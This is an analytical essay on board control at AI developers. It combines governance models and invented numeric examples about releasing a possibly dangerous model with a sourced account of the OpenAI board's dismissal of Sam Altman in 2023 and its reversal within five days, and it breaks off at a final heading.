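Insiders want a larger scale than is best for the company, by an amount *b*. Suppose that outsiders control the board but have not learned *p*. They lose something through not knowing *p* whoever decides, so only the rest of the loss matters to their choice:

- If they let the insiders decide, the insiders use their knowledge of *a* but overshoot by *b*, which costs *b*².
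- If they decide for themselves and learn nothing from the insiders, they have to guess *a*. This costs the variance of *a*, a measure of how widely it can vary.

If *b* is smaller than the standard deviation of *a*, the outsiders do better to let the insiders decide.

If the outside directors asked the insiders for *a* and then chose the scale themselves, insiders who want a larger project would exaggerate, and the outsiders would know it. Only a vague report is believable. Suppose *a* is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 12, and *b* is 2. The most that insiders can credibly tell the board is whether *a* is above or below 2. A board that decides using that report loses 7 on average, while one that lets the insiders decide loses only 4. If *b* is 4, the insiders cannot credibly tell the board anything. The board then loses 12 on average if it decides alone and 16 if it lets the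 insiders decide, so the outsiders should keep the decision.

Harris and Raviv found two reasons why control of the board matters, even though whoever has it can hand a decision to the other side. First, outsiders in control hand over too few decisions. Once they have learned something about *p*, they keep some choices that the insiders would have made better, and the company can end up worse off than if they had learned nothing. Second, control affects how hard outsiders work. Insiders in control never hand a decision to outsiders who have learned nothing, which can give outsiders more reason to study. Each member of a larger group of outsiders may also know less, because each relies on the others to study.

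On these assumptions, shareholders do best with insiders in control if the insiders' knowledge is so important that outsiders would always leave the decision to them. This happens only if *a* varies more than six times as widely as *p*. Outsiders should have control if the two kinds of knowledge are about equally important, or if the insiders' bias is larger than the standard deviation of *a*.

Harris and Raviv suggested that high-technology start-ups would tend to have insider-controlled boards with few outsiders. AI developers seem to fit this description, since their staff know a great deal that outsiders could not easily learn. But their insiders may also be unusually biased. Harris and Raviv measured the loss in terms of profit, and assumed that outside directors perfectly represent shareholders. If the loss is instead harm to a public mission, the insiders' bias *b* includes every reason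 they have to release a model more widely than the mission justifies, such as shares worth billions of dollars and fear of falling behind.

How much insiders' knowledge limits outside directors can also depend on the decision. Their knowledge probably matters much more than their bias when the company is choosing how to train a model, but their bias matters much more when the board is deciding whether to keep the chief executive. A sensible board might therefore leave training decisions entirely to managers and keep close control over whether the chief executive stays.

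Ignorance alone is not a good reason to take power away from outsiders. Harris and Raviv (2010), in *Control of Corporate Decisions*, rejected the claim that shareholder control must reduce a company's value because shareholders know too little. Shareholders can still leave a decision to better-informed managers when that is wise. But to do so they have to recognise what they don't know, as Kellogg Insight's *Shareholders vs. Management* explained. The same should apply to outside directors, though this is hard for them because they learn about the company from its managers.

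### An illustration: release or delay

The following example uses invented numbers to show how much an insider's word is worth. A board has to decide whether to release an AI model that is dangerous with a probability of 20%. Releasing a safe model is worth +10 to the mission, releasing a dangerous one is worth −60, and delay is worth 0. If the outsiders know nothing more, release is worth

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−60) = −4,

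so they should delay. This is a costly mistake four times out of five, because the model is usually safe.

Now suppose an insider knows whether the model is dangerous. The insider cares about the mission as much as the outsiders do, but also gains *b* from any release, through money, status or a lead over competitors. Releasing a dangerous model is therefore worth *b* − 60 to the insider, who will prefer to hold it back and tell the board the truth if *b* is below 60, but will call every model safe if *b* is above 60.

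| What the board does | If the model is safe | If the model is dangerous | Average value to the mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releases without advice | +10 | −60 | −4 |
| Delays without advice | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Trusts an insider with *b* below 60 | +10 | 0 | +8 |
| Trusts an insider with *b* above 60 | +10 | −60 | −4 |
| Uses a perfect independent test | +10 | 0 | +8, minus the cost of the test |

A biased insider can still be useful. Someone with a *b* of 50 has a large interest in releasing the model, but gives the board the same advice as someone with no interest. If *b* is above 60, the insider's advice is useless and the board should go back to delaying. It should then be willing to pay up to 8 for an independent test that reveals the truth, including the cost of any time the test takes.

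In practice, directors cannot observe *b*. Suppose they think there is a probability *q* that it is below 60. Trusting the insider is then worth

8*q* − 4(1 − *q*) = 12*q* − 4,

which is better than delay if *q* is more than one third. A board that considers the insider as likely to be honest as not should therefore accept the advice if it has no alternative. But this gains only 2 on average, so the board should still pay up to 6 for a perfect test.

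The power to refuse helps the outsiders only if they would use it when they don't know whether the model is dangerous. If the chance of danger were 10% instead of 20%, releasing the model without further information would be worth +3, and the board would approve it. A strongly biased insider could then get the model released by saying nothing. Releasing the model and refusing to are equally good when the chance of danger is one in seven, about 14%.

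The example may also be too pessimistic about biased insiders. Gillette, Noe and Rebello (2003), in *Corporate board composition, protocols, and voting behavior*, studied boards on which informed insiders wanted to approve every project and uninformed outsiders held a veto. The average project lost money, as release does in the example. In theory, such a board could either reject everything or approve only the good projects. In laboratory experiments, it usually approved only the good ones. But laboratory subjects do not have billions of dollars or years of work at stake. In later experiments, reported in *Board structures around the world*, the same researchers found that two-tiered boards often rejected good projects.

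### When the insider designs the test

The example assumes that somebody already knows whether the model is dangerous. With a new AI model, people often have to run tests to find out, and the company's managers usually decide which tests to run. *Board Bias, Information, and Investment Efficiency* (Gregor and Michaeli, 2024) studies a chief executive who wants to expand the company too much and can choose how to evaluate a project if it is new enough. It finds that only a very cautious board could restrain such a chief executive.

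The release decision shows why. Suppose that *b* is above 60 and the insider designs the test, while the board sees both the design and the result. The insider can choose a test that all safe models and two thirds of dangerous ones will pass. After a pass, the chance that the model is dangerous is one in seven, just low enough for the board to accept release. The board has correctly interpreted a genuine result, but on average release serves the mission no better than delay.

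A more cautious board might value the release of a dangerous model at −240 instead of −60. It would approve a model that passed the test only if the remaining chance of danger was at most 4%, so the insider would have to design a test that caught five out of every six dangerous models. By the original values, the mission would then gain 6 on average. But the same board would reject a model with a well-established 10% risk, even though releasing it would be worth +3 by the original values. Gregor and Michaeli likewise found that very cautious boards turned down worthwhile projects of a familiar kind. They concluded that the best board for shareholders was either neutral or very cautious, never slightly cautious.

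This conflicts less than it seems to with Adams and Ferreira's case for friendly boards, because the two theories deal with different situations. In Adams and Ferreira's model, the chief executive already has the information and decides whether to share it, as with a staff complaint or an accident report. In Gregor and Michaeli's, the chief executive decides what the company will find out, which is closer to the safety testing of a new model. A board may therefore need to be approachable when staff bring it bad news and very demanding about how tests are designed.

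### What the illustration leaves out

Insiders may not know whether a model is dangerous. If an honest insider judges both safe and dangerous models correctly 90% of the time, following their judgement is worth 6, compared with 8 if they were always right. At 60% accuracy, it is worth nothing. Uncertainty also makes insiders easier to tempt. An insider who is 90% accurate and thinks a model is dangerous knows it may still be safe, so a *b* of about 38 is enough to make release attractive, compared with 60 if they were certain it was dangerous.

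Boards and executives also deal with each other repeatedly, so an executive who misleads the directors once may lose their trust for years. That risk could keep even a strongly biased insider honest. But the directors have to discover the deception first, and a dangerous model might cause no visible harm for a long time. It might also cause so much harm that the executive's future credibility hardly matters.

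Finally, the example assumes that everyone agrees about what the outcomes are worth to the mission. Karnofsky observed that directors can interpret the same mission very differently. A charity that promises to help animals everywhere might concentrate on pets or on farm animals, and its directors would judge the chief executive accordingly. At an AI developer, an insider with no shares might sincerely believe that staying ahead of careless rivals is worth 65 to humanity, and would then release the dangerous model just as someone with a personal gain of 65 would. An independent test would not settle the disagreement, because both sides might already accept that the model is dangerous. The directors would have to decide for themselves how much a lead over rivals is worth, and they would need more than knowledge of how the model works to do so.

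## How did OpenAI's outside directors come to dismiss its chief executive in 2023?

On 17 November 2023, the board of the charity that controlled OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive and removed him as a director. Three outside directors, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, made the decision with Ilya Sutskever, a director who was also the company's chief scientist. They had concluded that they could not believe what Altman told them. Altman denies trying to deceive them, and he returned to the job within five days.

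The outside directors needed an insider's vote to dismiss Altman, and much of their evidence came from two of his executives.

### Where the evidence comes from

The directors said little in public at the time. Toner explained their reasons in a 2024 podcast interview, transcribed in Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member*. Most of the other first-hand evidence comes from the lawsuit in which Elon Musk accused Altman and Greg Brockman of abandoning OpenAI's mission. Musk helped found OpenAI in 2015, gave it $38 million and left its board in 2018. His lawyers wanted to show that Altman was untrustworthy, so at the trial in spring 2026 they presented testimony from former directors and executives about the dismissal.

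A jury rejected Musk's claims on 18 May 2026 because he had filed them too late, according to Ortutay's *Federal court rejects Elon Musk's claims against OpenAI* (2026). The nine jurors took less than two hours to reach an advisory verdict, which Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted in dismissing the case. They found that any harm to Musk had happened before the cut-off dates for his three claims (August 2021, November 2021 and August 2022), according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026). They did not have to decide whether Altman had misled his board in 2022 and 2023, so the verdict is not evidence either way. Bloomberg Law described the core claims as untested. Musk said he would appeal.

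The witnesses testified under oath, and lawyers for both sides could question them, so their accounts deserve more weight than anonymous remarks to reporters. But nearly all of them had something at stake. Toner and McCauley lost their board seats over the dismissal. Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer in 2023, has since co-founded her own AI company. Sutskever estimated his remaining stake in OpenAI at about $7 billion, according to Wang's *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026). In October 2025, he told Musk's lawyer that he thought OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees (*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*). These financial reasons to protect the company make what he confirmed against Altman more believable.

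### From nine directors to six

The board had nine members at the start of 2023. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever were insiders. The outsiders were D'Angelo, Toner, McCauley, the venture capitalist Reid Hoffman, the technology executive Shivon Zilis and Will Hurd, a former Republican congressman. Hoffman, Zilis and Hurd left within seven months, and nobody replaced them.

| Point in 2023 | Insiders | Outsiders | Votes for a majority of the full board |
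|---|---|---|---|
| Start of January | 3 | 6 | 5 |
| After Hoffman left in January | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| After Zilis left in March | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| After Hurd left in July | 3 | 3 | 4 |

In early January, any five of the six outsiders could have dismissed Altman without an insider's vote. By late July, dismissing him would have required the votes of all three remaining outsiders and one insider. Altman and Brockman were unlikely to agree, so in practice the outsiders needed Sutskever.

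The departures weakened the outsiders on paper, but Sutskever thought they made Altman easier to remove. He testified that he had considered proposing Altman's removal for at least a year, but that it wasn't feasible until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". Outsiders had held two thirds of the seats in January, but he still thought an attempt then would be hopeless because some of them were Altman's friends.

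The blogger TheZvi made the same kind of count in *OpenAI #12*. He thought that five of the original nine directors, not including Sutskever, were loyal to Altman. The other four, including Sutskever, eventually dismissed Altman. They were one vote short of a majority on a board of nine or eight. If TheZvi counted correctly, they gained a majority when the board shrank to seven in March 2023, four months before Hurd left.

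Loeber thought the dismissal would have been less likely if even one of the three directors who left had stayed. One more vote for Altman would not have stopped it, because the four who voted to dismiss him would still have been a majority of seven. But a seventh director might have changed a colleague's mind or warned Altman. Counting votes this way is also imprecise, because directors do not divide neatly into Altman's allies and opponents. Zilis, whom TheZvi treated as an ally, testified that she had raised concerns about him inside the company.

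The vacancies stayed open partly because the board was evenly split between three insiders and three outsiders, so neither group could elect a new director without a vote from the other. According to TBPN Digest (2025), a rough secondary account, Altman and Brockman repeatedly blocked AI safety experts whom other directors wanted to add, and the board argued for a year over which one to choose. A reader commenting on Loeber's essay, citing newspaper reports, also blamed a stalemate. TheZvi thought Altman had made a serious blunder by letting three allies go without first filling their seats. The commenter on Loeber's essay wrote that Altman had forced Hoffman out, which, if true, means Altman helped create the board that dismissed him.

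### The outsiders' own ties

None of the three outsiders who voted against Altman worked at OpenAI, but each had ties that critics thought might have affected their judgment.

D'Angelo ran the question-and-answer site Quora and its chatbot platform, Poe, which was both a customer and a competitor of OpenAI. Loeber thought that D'Angelo should have resigned when he began working on Poe, since Hoffman had left over less direct conflicts. It is unclear how this interest would have influenced D'Angelo, because Poe might have gained from a weaker competitor but would also have suffered if one of its main suppliers had collapsed.

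Toner worked at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and had previously worked at Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that once had a seat on OpenAI's board. McCauley, a technology entrepreneur, had joined the board in 2018. According to TBPN Digest, she was also on the British board of Effective Ventures, a charity that supports effective altruist projects. Both women advised the Centre for the Governance of AI.

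When OpenAI's lawyer questioned Sutskever, she tried to connect Toner to Anthropic, a competitor. She asked about Toner's link to Open Philanthropy, then about Holden Karnofsky, his wife Daniela Amodei, and Anthropic. Sutskever confirmed the marriage but knew only vaguely of Toner's link. Many people in the small field of AI safety could be connected to Anthropic in this way, and such connections do not show that anyone voted to help the company.

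A more serious possibility is that Toner and McCauley wanted to slow OpenAI down and used doubts about Altman's honesty as a pretext. Toner said in December 2023 that the decision was about trust and not AI safety (Fortune, 2023), though the fierce backlash gave her an obvious reason to say so. But D'Angelo and Sutskever had no comparable ties and reached the same conclusion, and executives made the complaints that started the process. Toner and McCauley's shared background may still have affected how much evidence they wanted before acting. Trust and safety were also hard to separate, because some of the statements they doubted were about safety reviews.

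Zilis had left the board eight months before the vote, so her ties to Musk matter mainly for judging the credibility of her testimony. She has four children with Musk and works for Neuralink, his brain-implant company, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Musk's lawyers represented her at the trial. Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026), who followed the trial for The Verge, noticed that her answers often differed slightly from those in her earlier deposition. But she sent Altman a kind message after his dismissal, which does not suggest a long-standing grudge.

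### What Altman allegedly kept from the board

The best-known example of the board not being informed is OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Toner testified that she found out from screenshots on Twitter. Robertson and colleagues quoted her as saying she was not surprised, because she was "used to the board not being very informed about things". Zilis said the entire board had expressed "extreme concern" about the release happening "without any semblance of board communication".

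The omission may have an innocent explanation. OpenAI's staff thought of ChatGPT as a modest research preview, and outside developers had been able to use the underlying model since March 2022. Chief executives do not tell their boards about every new product. However, if Altman alone decided what was important enough to mention, the directors had no chance to disagree with his choices.

Altman also owned the OpenAI Startup Fund. Toner said that he never told the board this and kept describing himself as an independent director with no financial interest in the company. As chief executive, he could not have been independent under a stock exchange's test, whatever he owned. According to TheZvi's summary of a Wall Street Journal article, Altman explained that his ownership was temporary and for tax reasons. If that is true, he may have expected no profit from it. But OpenAI had a rule that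 only directors without stakes could vote on certain conflicts of interest, and the board could not apply that rule properly unless directors disclosed all their holdings, including those they considered harmless.

Zilis described a related worry about Helion, a nuclear energy company in which Altman and Brockman had invested. OpenAI was considering a deal with Helion, which did not yet have a product, and she could not see why OpenAI would bet heavily on such a speculative technology.

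The other complaints concern GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and its successor, GPT-4 Turbo. OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint safety board, separate from the board of directors, that was supposed to review models before release. Three disputes about the safety board are easy to confuse.

| Dispute | What allegedly happened | Whom it left misinformed |
|---|---|---|
| Three new features for GPT-4, winter 2022 | Altman said that the safety board had approved all three, but Toner later found that it had approved only one | The directors |
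| Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India | Microsoft started the test without the safety board's approval, and Altman did not report the breach | The directors |
| GPT-4 Turbo, 2023 | Altman said that OpenAI's lawyers thought the model did not need a safety review, but the top lawyer denied having said so | Murati |

*The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* covers the first dispute, and TheZvi's summary covers all three. Press accounts sometimes merge the last two. For example, according to one report of McCauley's testimony, reposted by SarkariForms, Altman wrongly claimed that GPT-4 Turbo needed no review before a launch in India. But the Indian test involved an earlier model. Altman was accused of keeping quiet about that test and, in the separate dispute over GPT-4 Turbo, of misquoting a lawyer.

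The evidence is strongest for the first dispute, because Toner checked the claim herself. It is weaker for the GPT-4 Turbo dispute. Sutskever included that episode in his memo to the directors, but he had learned of it from Murati and never asked the lawyer, Jason Kwon, about it. He said in his deposition that he did not know whether the model had gone through the safety board or whether Altman had wanted it to.

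David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified that a nonprofit's board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe, according to Piedmont Exedra. Musk's side was paying him $1,500 an hour, and his opinion relied on facts that Musk's lawyer asked him to assume. His point is still a good one, because directors who excused a false report whenever the model proved harmless would learn which reports were false only after something had gone wrong.

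Toner also said that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes. She compared making AI models to alchemy rather than chemistry, and said the safety board's methods had become "somewhat less slapdash" over time. With processes that loose, an executive might sincerely believe that a feature had been reviewed when the reviewers thought otherwise, and the outside directors were badly placed to tell an honest mistake from deception. According to TBPN Digest, Toner and McCauley were frustrated that they lacked the technical knowledge to judge how risky the GPT models were.

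### Toner's paper and the attempt to remove her

In October 2023, Toner and her co-authors published a research paper for policymakers that seemed critical of OpenAI and more favourable to Anthropic. Altman was unhappy about the paper, which came out while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating how OpenAI used data.

Altman had some reason to object to Toner's article, since a company can reasonably expect its directors not to make a regulator's investigation harder for it. Sutskever, who would soon vote with Toner to dismiss Altman, testified that he had found the article strange and "not far from obviously inappropriate". He discussed her removal with Altman and at one point supported it. But OpenAI's directors owed their loyalty to its charitable purpose. A director who studies AI policy for a living could argue that giving governments an honest comparison of developers served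 that purpose well, even if it embarrassed OpenAI.

Toner said the issue in Altman's dismissal was that he had lied to other directors to push her off the board, not the paper's content. According to TheZvi's summary, Altman told Sutskever that McCauley thought Toner should leave the board, though McCauley had never said so. *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* (2026) gives a similar account from the trial.

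McCauley's opinion would have been so valuable because the board had only six members. If removing a director took four votes, the three insiders needed one outsider to join them, and McCauley would have been the fourth vote. With Toner gone, the insiders would have outnumbered the outsiders by three to two and could have filled the empty seats as they liked if they voted together.

By Toner's account, the directors were already seriously discussing whether to dismiss Altman when this happened in late October. It was still probably the most damaging of the incidents, because the directors could check it by talking to one another. It also concerned control of the board, so a director who might have forgiven a late product announcement had less reason to forgive this.

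### A pattern of small incidents

Toner testified that no single incident caused the dismissal. She described "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to the board's oversight, as Ortutay and O'Brien reported in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (2026). In her interview, she said that Altman could always give a harmless-sounding explanation for each case.

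A series of incidents can be convincing even if each is weak evidence. Suppose the directors initially think there is a 5% chance that their chief executive habitually deceives them, and each incident is three times as likely if he does as if he doesn't. After one incident, the chance rises to about 14%, and a sensible board would accept his explanation. After five independent incidents, it is about 93%.

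But the incidents at OpenAI may not have been independent. A busy chief executive who gave the board little thought might have failed to mention ChatGPT, the fund and the Indian test for the same innocent reason, and three omissions would then be little stronger evidence than one. Directors who have begun to distrust someone also remember the bad examples better than the many times he told them the truth. The alleged statement about McCauley is harder to explain as an oversight, because it was not an omission.

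The directors did not need to settle whether Altman was dishonest or careless, because they depended on him for most of what they knew about the company. McCauley testified that the board had a duty to oversee the commercial business but little confidence that the information it received was good enough for informed decisions. An honest chief executive who habitually left things out would have caused the same problem, though he might have been easier to correct. Toner said that the directors had been trying to set up better procedures before the autumn, and that the executives who complained about Altman had told them he could not or would not change.

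Altman disputes this picture of him. He testified that he considered himself "an honest and trustworthy businessperson", that he "was not trying to deceive the board" and that there had been "misunderstandings". When Musk's lawyer put the accusations of lying to him, he mostly asked to see the specific testimony or said he was not aware of it, according to Gold and Delouya's *There was a ‘morale boost’ when Elon Musk left OpenAI*. He called the events of 2023 an "incredible betrayal". His denials are mostly general, so they are hard to test against particular incidents. The former directors have not published the records outsiders would need to check their side either, and Toner said she could not share all of her examples.

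### Sutskever's memo

The outside directors had their own experience of Altman, but they knew little about how he treated his staff. Sutskever testified that he did not often deal with Toner or McCauley in 2023, and that he saw McCauley at OpenAI's offices about as often as the board met. Toner lived in Washington at least part of the time.

This changed when Sutskever approached Toner with his concerns. In October, two executives told the board what it was like to work for Altman, which they had not felt comfortable doing before. They used the phrase "psychological abuse" and supported their complaints with screenshots. One reason for their earlier silence may be that, according to TheZvi's summary, after Murati gave Altman critical feedback, he brought the head of human resources to their private meetings until Murati said she would not share the feedback with the board.

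Sutskever discussed his concerns with the three outsiders, and one or all of them asked him for supporting screenshots. He thought the request had most likely come from D'Angelo. In response, he wrote a 52-page memo, in which he accused Altman on the first page of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. Sutskever believed the board should dismiss Altman. He also wrote a similar memo criticising Brockman.

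Sutskever sent the memo about Altman only to the three outside directors, in a disappearing email, because he feared a leak. He said that if Altman had learned of the discussions, Altman would have found a way "to make them disappear".

Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. So did the memo's claims about how Altman had left Y Combinator, the start-up investor he used to run, and how Brockman had left the payments company Stripe. Murati said she had heard the Y Combinator story from another executive, Brad Lightcap. Sutskever, who said he had "fully believed" Murati, did not ask Lightcap or Brockman whether the stories were true.

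Sutskever also did not speak to Kwon about the GPT-4 Turbo dispute, or to Diane Yoon, who had attended some of the meetings between Murati and Altman that the memo described. As far as he knew, no director spoke to Peter Welinder, whom the memo named as a witness. The memo suggested talking to two more colleagues, Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder, and Sutskever did not know whether anybody had. When OpenAI's lawyer asked why he had not interviewed the people in the memo, he said it hadn't occurred to him.

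These gaps made the case weaker than its length suggested. The directors had heard from two senior executives, but one of them was largely passing on what the other had given him, so they were not fully independent sources. The screenshots were better evidence than memories because they contained Altman's own words, but they left out whatever Murati did not choose to capture. Lightcap, Kwon and Yoon could have confirmed or corrected particular stories in a few minutes each.

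Sutskever did have some first-hand knowledge. He said that Altman had told him and Jakub Pachocki, another leading researcher, conflicting things about how the company would be run. According to TheZvi's summary, Altman promised each of them that he could direct the company's research. Sutskever therefore had a personal grievance, and his own position may have been at stake. His account could still be true, but the outside directors had good reason to check it with someone who had no part in the quarrel.

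By 2025, Sutskever agreed that more checking would have been wise. He said second-hand knowledge could be very useful, but was "an invitation for further investigation". He did not withdraw his accusations, and said he had learned no facts that changed his view of the GPT-4 Turbo episode.

Murati's testimony in 2026 supported much of the memo. She described Altman as "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", creating chaos and sometimes deceiving her. But she also said she had wanted him to remain chief executive. According to TheZvi, the directors had been counting on her support. They seem to have assumed that because she had complained so seriously about Altman, she would want him gone.

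### A decision in secret

The outside directors did not interview more people because doing so might have alerted Altman. Toner said it was clear to all four of them that he would do everything in his power to stop them as soon as he suspected anything. They therefore told almost nobody in advance except their lawyers.

They may well have been right about this. Altman had allegedly just tried to remove one of them, and if he had persuaded Sutskever to change sides, the outsiders would have lost their majority. Each additional interview would have improved the evidence but increased the risk of a leak. If each of six interviews had a 10% chance of reaching Altman, the chance that he would hear about at least one was 47%. (The figure of 10% is invented, but many employees would have found it hard to keep such a conversation from their chief executive.)

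But some checks would have carried much less risk. The directors could have asked Murati directly whether she thought Altman should go, since she already knew about the complaints. They could also have asked Kwon a routine question about which models needed a safety review, without mentioning Altman's job.

Toner said the directors had talked everything over intensively for several weeks before deciding, but Sutskever thought they had rushed because the board was inexperienced "in board matters". D'Angelo and McCauley had served for five years, so he cannot have meant that all the directors were new. His criticism also applies to him, since he was a director, and he had since come to regret his part in the dismissal.

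Both descriptions could be accurate. The directors seem to have spent weeks deciding whether Altman should go, and much less time testing the evidence or finding out how others would react. Outsiders who had little contact with the staff could not easily have predicted their reaction. Even Sutskever, who worked there every day, had not expected the employees to feel strongly either way.

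## Why was the dismissal reversed within five days?

The outside directors reversed Altman's dismissal because nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had promised to employ them. After the board removed Altman and Brockman, it had four members, so the three outside directors, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, could still outvote Ilya Sutskever when he changed sides. But if the staff had left, the directors would have kept legal control of a company with almost no employees.

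### From Friday to Tuesday

On Thursday 16 November 2023, the four directors signed the document dismissing Altman, as Field reported in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (2026). OpenAI announced the decision the next day and named Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive. Its only stated reason was that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board. Employees found out from the public announcement, according to Fortune (2023). The directors had not consulted Microsoft either, although it had pledged up to $13 billion to OpenAI. Brockman, who lost his position as chairman, resigned within hours, as did several senior researchers, including Jakub Pachocki and Szymon Sidor.

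On Saturday the 18th, investors and staff pressed for Altman's return. By that night, most employees, including Murati, had publicly backed him and Brockman, according to SemiAnalysis. That weekend, the directors spoke to Anthropic's leaders about a merger.

Altman went back to OpenAI's headquarters on Sunday the 19th while the two sides negotiated. That night the board rejected him again and replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch. Microsoft then offered jobs in a new research subsidiary to Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to follow them.

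In the staff letter, which began circulating on Monday the 20th, employees demanded that every director resign and that Altman and Brockman return. Sutskever signed the letter and wrote publicly that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions. The other three directors still refused, and were prepared to find out whether the employees would really quit, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023).

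On Tuesday the 21st, Altman discussed possible directors with Microsoft's executives by text message. By the evening he was proposing a board of three: Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive; Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary; and D'Angelo. The two sides agreed late that night. Altman returned as chief executive but not as a director, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board.

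Reports disagree about how many people signed the letter, partly because the number grew throughout Monday. Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023) put it at around 500 at first and more than 700 by the afternoon. The Irish Times gave the most precise count, 747 of 770 employees (97%) by the end of the day. Field gave a later total of more than 750. The Associated Press (2023) could not confirm that every signatory worked at OpenAI, but nobody seriously disputes that the great majority of the staff signed.

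### What gave the staff their power

OpenAI's value depended on a few hundred people who knew how to build its models. The board could not make them stay after it dismissed the chief executive, and it could not have replaced them in a week. However, the employees' letter did not commit anyone to leaving, as its signatories wrote only that they "may choose to resign", according to InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter*.

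Microsoft's offer made leaving much easier. A researcher who resigned alone would have had to find a job and a new team, but Microsoft promised to hire everybody and keep them together under Altman. Fortune (2023) credited this guarantee with forcing the board to back down. Microsoft had little reason to withdraw the offer, since the company would benefit whether Altman ran OpenAI or worked for Microsoft. Other employers were recruiting too, and Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, offered to match the pay of any OpenAI researcher. On Monday, Murati urged Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, to show support publicly so that researchers would not go to "Demis or Elon" (Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk).

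The staff also had money at stake. Investors led by Thrive Capital were about to buy shares from employees at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. They had not yet sent the money, and Fortune (2023) called the deal "as good as dead" without Altman. *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns*, by Heeter and Clark, reports that the investors planned to buy up to $1 billion of stock, possibly more. That would average about $1.3 million for each of the 770 employees if nobody else sold, though other shareholders could take part and some employees held far more than others. Plans for the sale resumed as soon as Altman returned.

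DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip*, relaying a Business Insider report, quotes one employee who admitted that Altman was "not the best CEO" but said that millions of dollars were at stake. A former employee called the threat to join Microsoft "sort of a bluff that ultimately worked". Best of AI, summarising the same report, added that staff considered Microsoft slow and bureaucratic, and doubted that it would replace their equity in full. These remarks are anonymous and come from too few people to represent the 747 who signed the letter.

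Loyalty to Altman, who was a popular chief executive, probably mattered as well. The researchers who resigned on Friday gave up their jobs before Microsoft had offered them anything, so their resignations are better evidence of conviction than signatures on Monday's employee letter.

Finally, many employees were angry that the board would not explain itself. The board had made only a vague accusation about candour, and the decision looked even more arbitrary after a company statement denied that it had anything to do with "malfeasance" or with financial, safety or security practices. At one meeting, Murati and other executives gave the directors 30 minutes to explain themselves or resign, and threatened to quit if they did neither, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*. Even Shear, the chief executive whom the directors had chosen, publicly promised to investigate how they had reached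 their decision, according to PYMNTS.

The directors may have kept quiet partly to protect the executives who had given them evidence. If so, the staff could not weigh that evidence, and many assumed there was none.

### How a bluff can become a real threat

An employee who would much rather stay at OpenAI may still leave if enough colleagues do. Suppose that an employee's job and shares are worth *V* when everybody stays, and that they lose value in proportion to *x*, the fraction of colleagues who leave. A job at Microsoft is worth *W*. The employee does better to leave if

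*V*(1 − *x*) < *W*, which means *x* > 1 − *W*/*V*.

Suppose a job at the company is worth *V* = 10 to an employee if everyone stays, and the job Microsoft offers is worth *W* = 4. An employee who quits alone loses 6, so the board can ignore a threat from one person. But if more than 60% of the staff leave, each remaining employee is better off leaving too. The first 500 or so signatories were about 65% of the staff, so if everyone expected them to leave, the threat had already passed that threshold. Without Microsoft's offer, the next best job might be worth only 2, and an employee would stay unless more than 80% of the others left.

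The figures are invented, but they show how the employees' threat to leave could be dangerous even if each of them was bluffing. Hardly anyone in the example wants to work at Microsoft. Yet once 97% have signed, the employee should leave if they think at least 62% of the signatories mean it. The directors could not find out how many meant it without risking the company.

The early signatures are stronger evidence of what staff wanted than the late ones. The first signatories took some risk by defying a board that had just dismissed their chief executive. By Monday afternoon, it was riskier not to sign, because Altman might soon return and few names would be missing. Some employees told Business Insider that they had felt pressured. The letter therefore shows that almost nobody would openly side with the board, but not that 97% of the staff thought its decision was wrong.

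### People who signed for different reasons

Rosie Campbell, a safety researcher, testified that she signed the employee letter because she feared her colleagues would end up at Microsoft. She may still have been putting the mission ahead of Altman, since a safety researcher could reasonably think that the staff would do less harm at a company controlled by a charity than at an ordinary corporation, even if the charity's directors did not trust the company's chief executive.

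Murati's position was harder to reconcile with her earlier conduct. She had supplied much of the evidence against Altman, yet she was the first to sign the letter. She testified that she had wanted him to stay and had pressed the directors for a fuller justification because OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart", Khaleej Times reported. Someone can complain about a manager and still not want the board to dismiss him, but Murati knew more than most signatories did. Early on Monday she texted Altman that the directors had taken her through all their reasons. The two exchanged 78 messages in 14 hours, and one suggests that she had rehired him while she was interim chief executive.

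Toner testified that Murati seemed "totally uninterested" in telling her team how much her own conversations with the board had contributed to the dismissal. According to Field, Toner thought that Murati was waiting to see which side would win, and did not realise that her own choice would help decide it.

Sutskever said he signed to keep the company from being destroyed, according to Fortune (2026). The staff had also been pressing him all weekend to change his mind. When Musk's lawyer asked whether he had been worried about losing his equity, he said no, but his own lawyer told him not to say how much it had been worth. He later voted to reinstate Altman. His vote alone could not bring Altman back, but his signature showed the staff that the board was divided. Murati cited the signature that morning when she told a Microsoft executive that the directors seemed close to resigning.

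### Could OpenAI's destruction have served its mission?

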